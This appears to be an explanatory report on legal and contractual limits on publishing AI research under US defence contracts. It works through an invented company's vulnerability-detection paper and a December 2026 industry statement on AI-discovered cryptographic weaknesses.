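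Neither ruling is necessarily final. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court hadn't announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

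Until then, an agency that excludes a company can cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling if the company both refused a contract term and criticised the agency in public. But the term Anthropic refused concerned how the military could use its product, not what the company could publish. Stanford lost a contract because it refused a term, and it won in court because that term restricted speech. An AI company that loses an award for rejecting a publication veto should therefore challenge the veto itself, because it then doesn't have to prove that officials wanted to punish it for speaking.

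## What would one AI paper have to clear? A worked case

Pinemoor is an invented AI company. Six of its researchers have written a paper on how well language models find flaws in software. They want to release it with a benchmark of 400 known flaws in open-source programs. Pinemoor paid for the core experiment and ran it on its own computers.

The Air Force pays Pinemoor to adapt its main model to check aircraft maintenance software. The contract is unclassified, but it contains the Pentagon's disclosure clause, and no official has determined that any of the work is fundamental research. Pinemoor also has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which examined the main model before release. One author, a security engineer, helped the National Security Agency (NSA) in an earlier job and signed Form 4414 to get access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

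Two of the other authors work on the Air Force project. There they noticed that the model finds more flaws if it first writes a small program to trigger each one, and they added this step to the paper's method. The engineer has drafted a page on the flaws that attackers look for first, but hasn't shown it to anyone. Pinemoor also wants to release the weights of a small model it trained on public bug reports. A version of that model tuned on Air Force code scores better.

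### The paper, part by part

| Part | Duty | Who must approve | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | Probably none | Nobody | Whether it pertains to the contract, since the Air Force's tool uses it too |
| Trigger step | Disclosure clause | Contracting officer | When the officer will answer |
| Page on attackers | Form 4414 | NSA | How much the NSA will cut |
| Dataset of 400 flaws | Probably none | Nobody | Whether the engineer's classified knowledge influenced the choice of flaws |
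| Scores from the original method | Probably none | Nobody | Whether they reveal weaknesses in the Air Force's tool |
| Small model's weights | Probably none | Nobody | Whether the training used anything from the Air Force work |
| Weights tuned on Air Force code | Disclosure clause, and perhaps the rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Contracting officer, plus the agency responsible for any CUI | How much of the code the model memorised |
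| Mention of the government test | Whatever the testing agreement requires | CAISSI, if the agreement gives it a say; another agency, if the test used its secrets | What such agreements usually require |

Pinemoor can't rely on private funding alone, because the DFARS clause covers anything that pertains to the contract, no matter who paid for it. The original method still looks safe to publish without approval, because the team developed it on public code before the Air Force work began and Pinemoor uses it for all its customers. The trigger step needs approval because the team discovered it while working for the Air Force, even though their description of it contains no Air Force code.

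The scores are harder to judge. If the paper reveals that the main model misses a third of memory errors, and the public knows that the Air Force uses this model, a hostile government could guess what the Air Force's checks miss, so officials have a legitimate reason to care about a private experiment. But any customer could run the same test on the same commercial model, so restricting the scores would protect very little. Pinemoor should publish them without mentioning the Air Force. For more certainty, it could ask the contracting officer to confirm in writing that the scores don't pertain to the contract. If the officer disagrees, though, Pinemoor would have to wait for approval or publish against a written warning.

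The team also has to check which runs produced the scores. If those runs used the trigger step, the team can't explain its results properly without describing that step. Rerunning the benchmark with the original method would take some computing time, but the paper would no longer depend on the contracting officer's answer.

Pinemoor knows what its testing agreement requires, but no real agreement between the centre and a developer is public, so there is no typical clause to use in this example. Unless the agreement clearly lets Pinemoor mention the centre's test, the company should leave it out of the paper until CAISSI agrees. The paper doesn't need the centre's results, because Pinemoor ran its own tests.

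### The calendar

On Monday 1 February 2027, the team decides to seek permission to release everything except the tuned weights, and to submit the paper to a conference. The conference's reviewers work outside Pinemoor, so sending them the paper counts as a release. The dates below allow for federal holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Step | When an answer is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The engineer sends the page on attackers to the NSA | 16 March, after 30 working days |
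| 1 February | Pinemoor asks CAISSI about mentioning the test | No public deadline; the agreement may set one |
| 17 March | Pinemoor sends the complete paper to the contracting officer | No official deadline |
| 31 March | Earliest release date Pinemoor can propose, 10 business days after its request | Pinemoor still needs written approval |
| 9 June | Last day for the engineer to appeal, if the NSA refuses on 16 March | Depends on the NSA's appeal procedure |

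The engineer's page has to go to the NSA before it goes to the co-authors, the contracting officer or the conference's reviewers, because none of them has SCI access. A Justice Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the same order for material that the department reviews.

If the contracting officer is slow to answer, Pinemoor could save about six weeks by asking about the trigger step on 1 February, while the NSA reads the engineer's page. If the NSA's changes then affected the description of the trigger step, Pinemoor would have to ask the officer again. Either way, Pinemoor can't predict when the officer will answer, which might be the next day or in six months.

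An NSA refusal could add months. The engineer can't use the Justice Department's appeal procedure, because the NSA is the reviewer. Under that procedure, the department processes appeals within 15 days. An author who still disagrees can announce that they intend to publish, and the department then has 30 working days to decide whether the passage is worth a lawsuit and, if so, go to court.

None of this has to delay the main findings. Pinemoor could release the dataset, the original method, its scores and the small model's weights on 1 February, then add the trigger step and the engineer's page to a later version. The first version must not include any hint of what the engineer's page contains.

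### Changing one fact at a time

Pinemoor could publish the most if it had never signed the defence contract. It would need no approval for the trigger step if the team had discovered it in its own work, and the doubts about the original method, the scores and the small model would disappear. Only the engineer's page and the mention of the government test might still need permission. Ending the contract now wouldn't help, because the disclosure clause has no end date.

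A written fundamental research determination would free less of the paper for publication. It could cover the trigger step, but only if the contracting officer accepted that step as part of a research project involving no covered defense information, and a tool for checking real Air Force software looks more like product development. It couldn't cover the core experiment, because the exception applies only to a project that the contracting office scoped and negotiated with the contractor. So if an official decided that Pinemoor's privately funded scores pertained to the contract, those scores would have less protection than fundamental research that the Air Force had paid for.

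Removing the engineer from the project would free one page from review and save about six weeks, but another author would have to write that page from public sources without the engineer's help. Deleting the engineer's name from the paper would change nothing. The Justice Department's rule also covers someone who helps a ghost writer, spouse, friend or editor prepare the material, and a court would probably read Form 4414 similarly.

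An agency-supplied dataset would add more restrictions. Suppose the Air Force gave Pinemoor 60 flaws from its own software, marked as controlled, and the team added them to the benchmark. Pinemoor couldn't release those flaws without permission, and a single average over all 460 would mix restricted results with public ones. Pinemoor would also have trouble testing other companies' models. Under the security clause in the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a contractor can send covered defense information to an outside cloud service only if the service meets federal security requirements.

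If a researcher accidentally uploaded those 60 flaws to the public repository, Pinemoor would probably have to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The team should keep the Air Force's flaws in a separate test and leave the public benchmark at 400.

### Records and contract wording

Much of the doubt arises because two authors worked on both projects. Pinemoor could have given the Air Force work to a separate team with its own code repository and computers. If it couldn't spare the staff, it should at least have kept:

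- a dated history of the code, to prove that the original method came before the contract;
- time and spending records for each experiment;
- a list of the data used to train each version of the small model;
- a public source for each claim about attackers, and a note of who wrote it.

The company could also have asked for clearer terms before it signed. These would have answered most of its questions:

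- Information pertains to the contract only if Pinemoor receives it from the government under the contract or first produces it while doing the contract work. Separate research at Pinemoor's own expense doesn't count.
- The contracting officer approves in advance the release of general methods for finding software flaws, provided that the release contains no Air Force code and doesn't identify an Air Force system.
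- The officer will answer other requests within 15 business days and give reasons for any refusal. If the officer misses the deadline, the request goes to a named senior official.
- Pinemoor may state that CAISSI tested a model. CAISSI has 10 business days to check a longer description for classified or confidential information, and can't object on other grounds.

Advance approval is probably the easiest of these to get, because the disclosure clause already lets the officer approve a release in writing. A rule that silence counts as consent would help Pinemoor more, but few officials would agree to one, since Pinemoor could then release something sensitive because an official missed a single email.

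None of this wording would change the engineer's duty under Form 4414, so Pinemoor can only choose who works on which page.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Outsiders should be careful about inferring a legal duty from a company's silence, as a real case shows. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

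The companies explained that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They didn't mention a contract, a testing agreement or an order to withhold anything.

The government's public response didn't cite a contract either. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who wrote that AI companies must act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the White House Accord. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed that accord in September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

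Anthropic's earlier publications suggest that it considers whether an attack threatens systems in use. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic also disclosed a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, and independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, according to Caputo and colleagues. But Anthropic withheld its methods when the weaknesses affected cryptography that protects the internet.

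A company with no government ties would have good reason to do the same. That doesn't prove Anthropic and OpenAI were legally free to publish. Their consultation with the government might have involved advice, a request for delay or a right to refuse, and the companies haven't disclosed which. Officials might also have given them classified information in return, such as which government systems were most exposed, and anyone who received it would have to protect it. But under the rules on classified information and CUI, a company that tells the government about a weakness it discovered privately doesn't normally make its research government property.

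Pinemoor would face a smaller version of this decision if its model found a previously unknown flaw in a popular program while the team was building the benchmark. If the discovery came from its private work, none of the agreements in this example would clearly require Pinemoor to keep it secret. The team should still wait to add the flaw to the dataset until the program's developers have fixed it.
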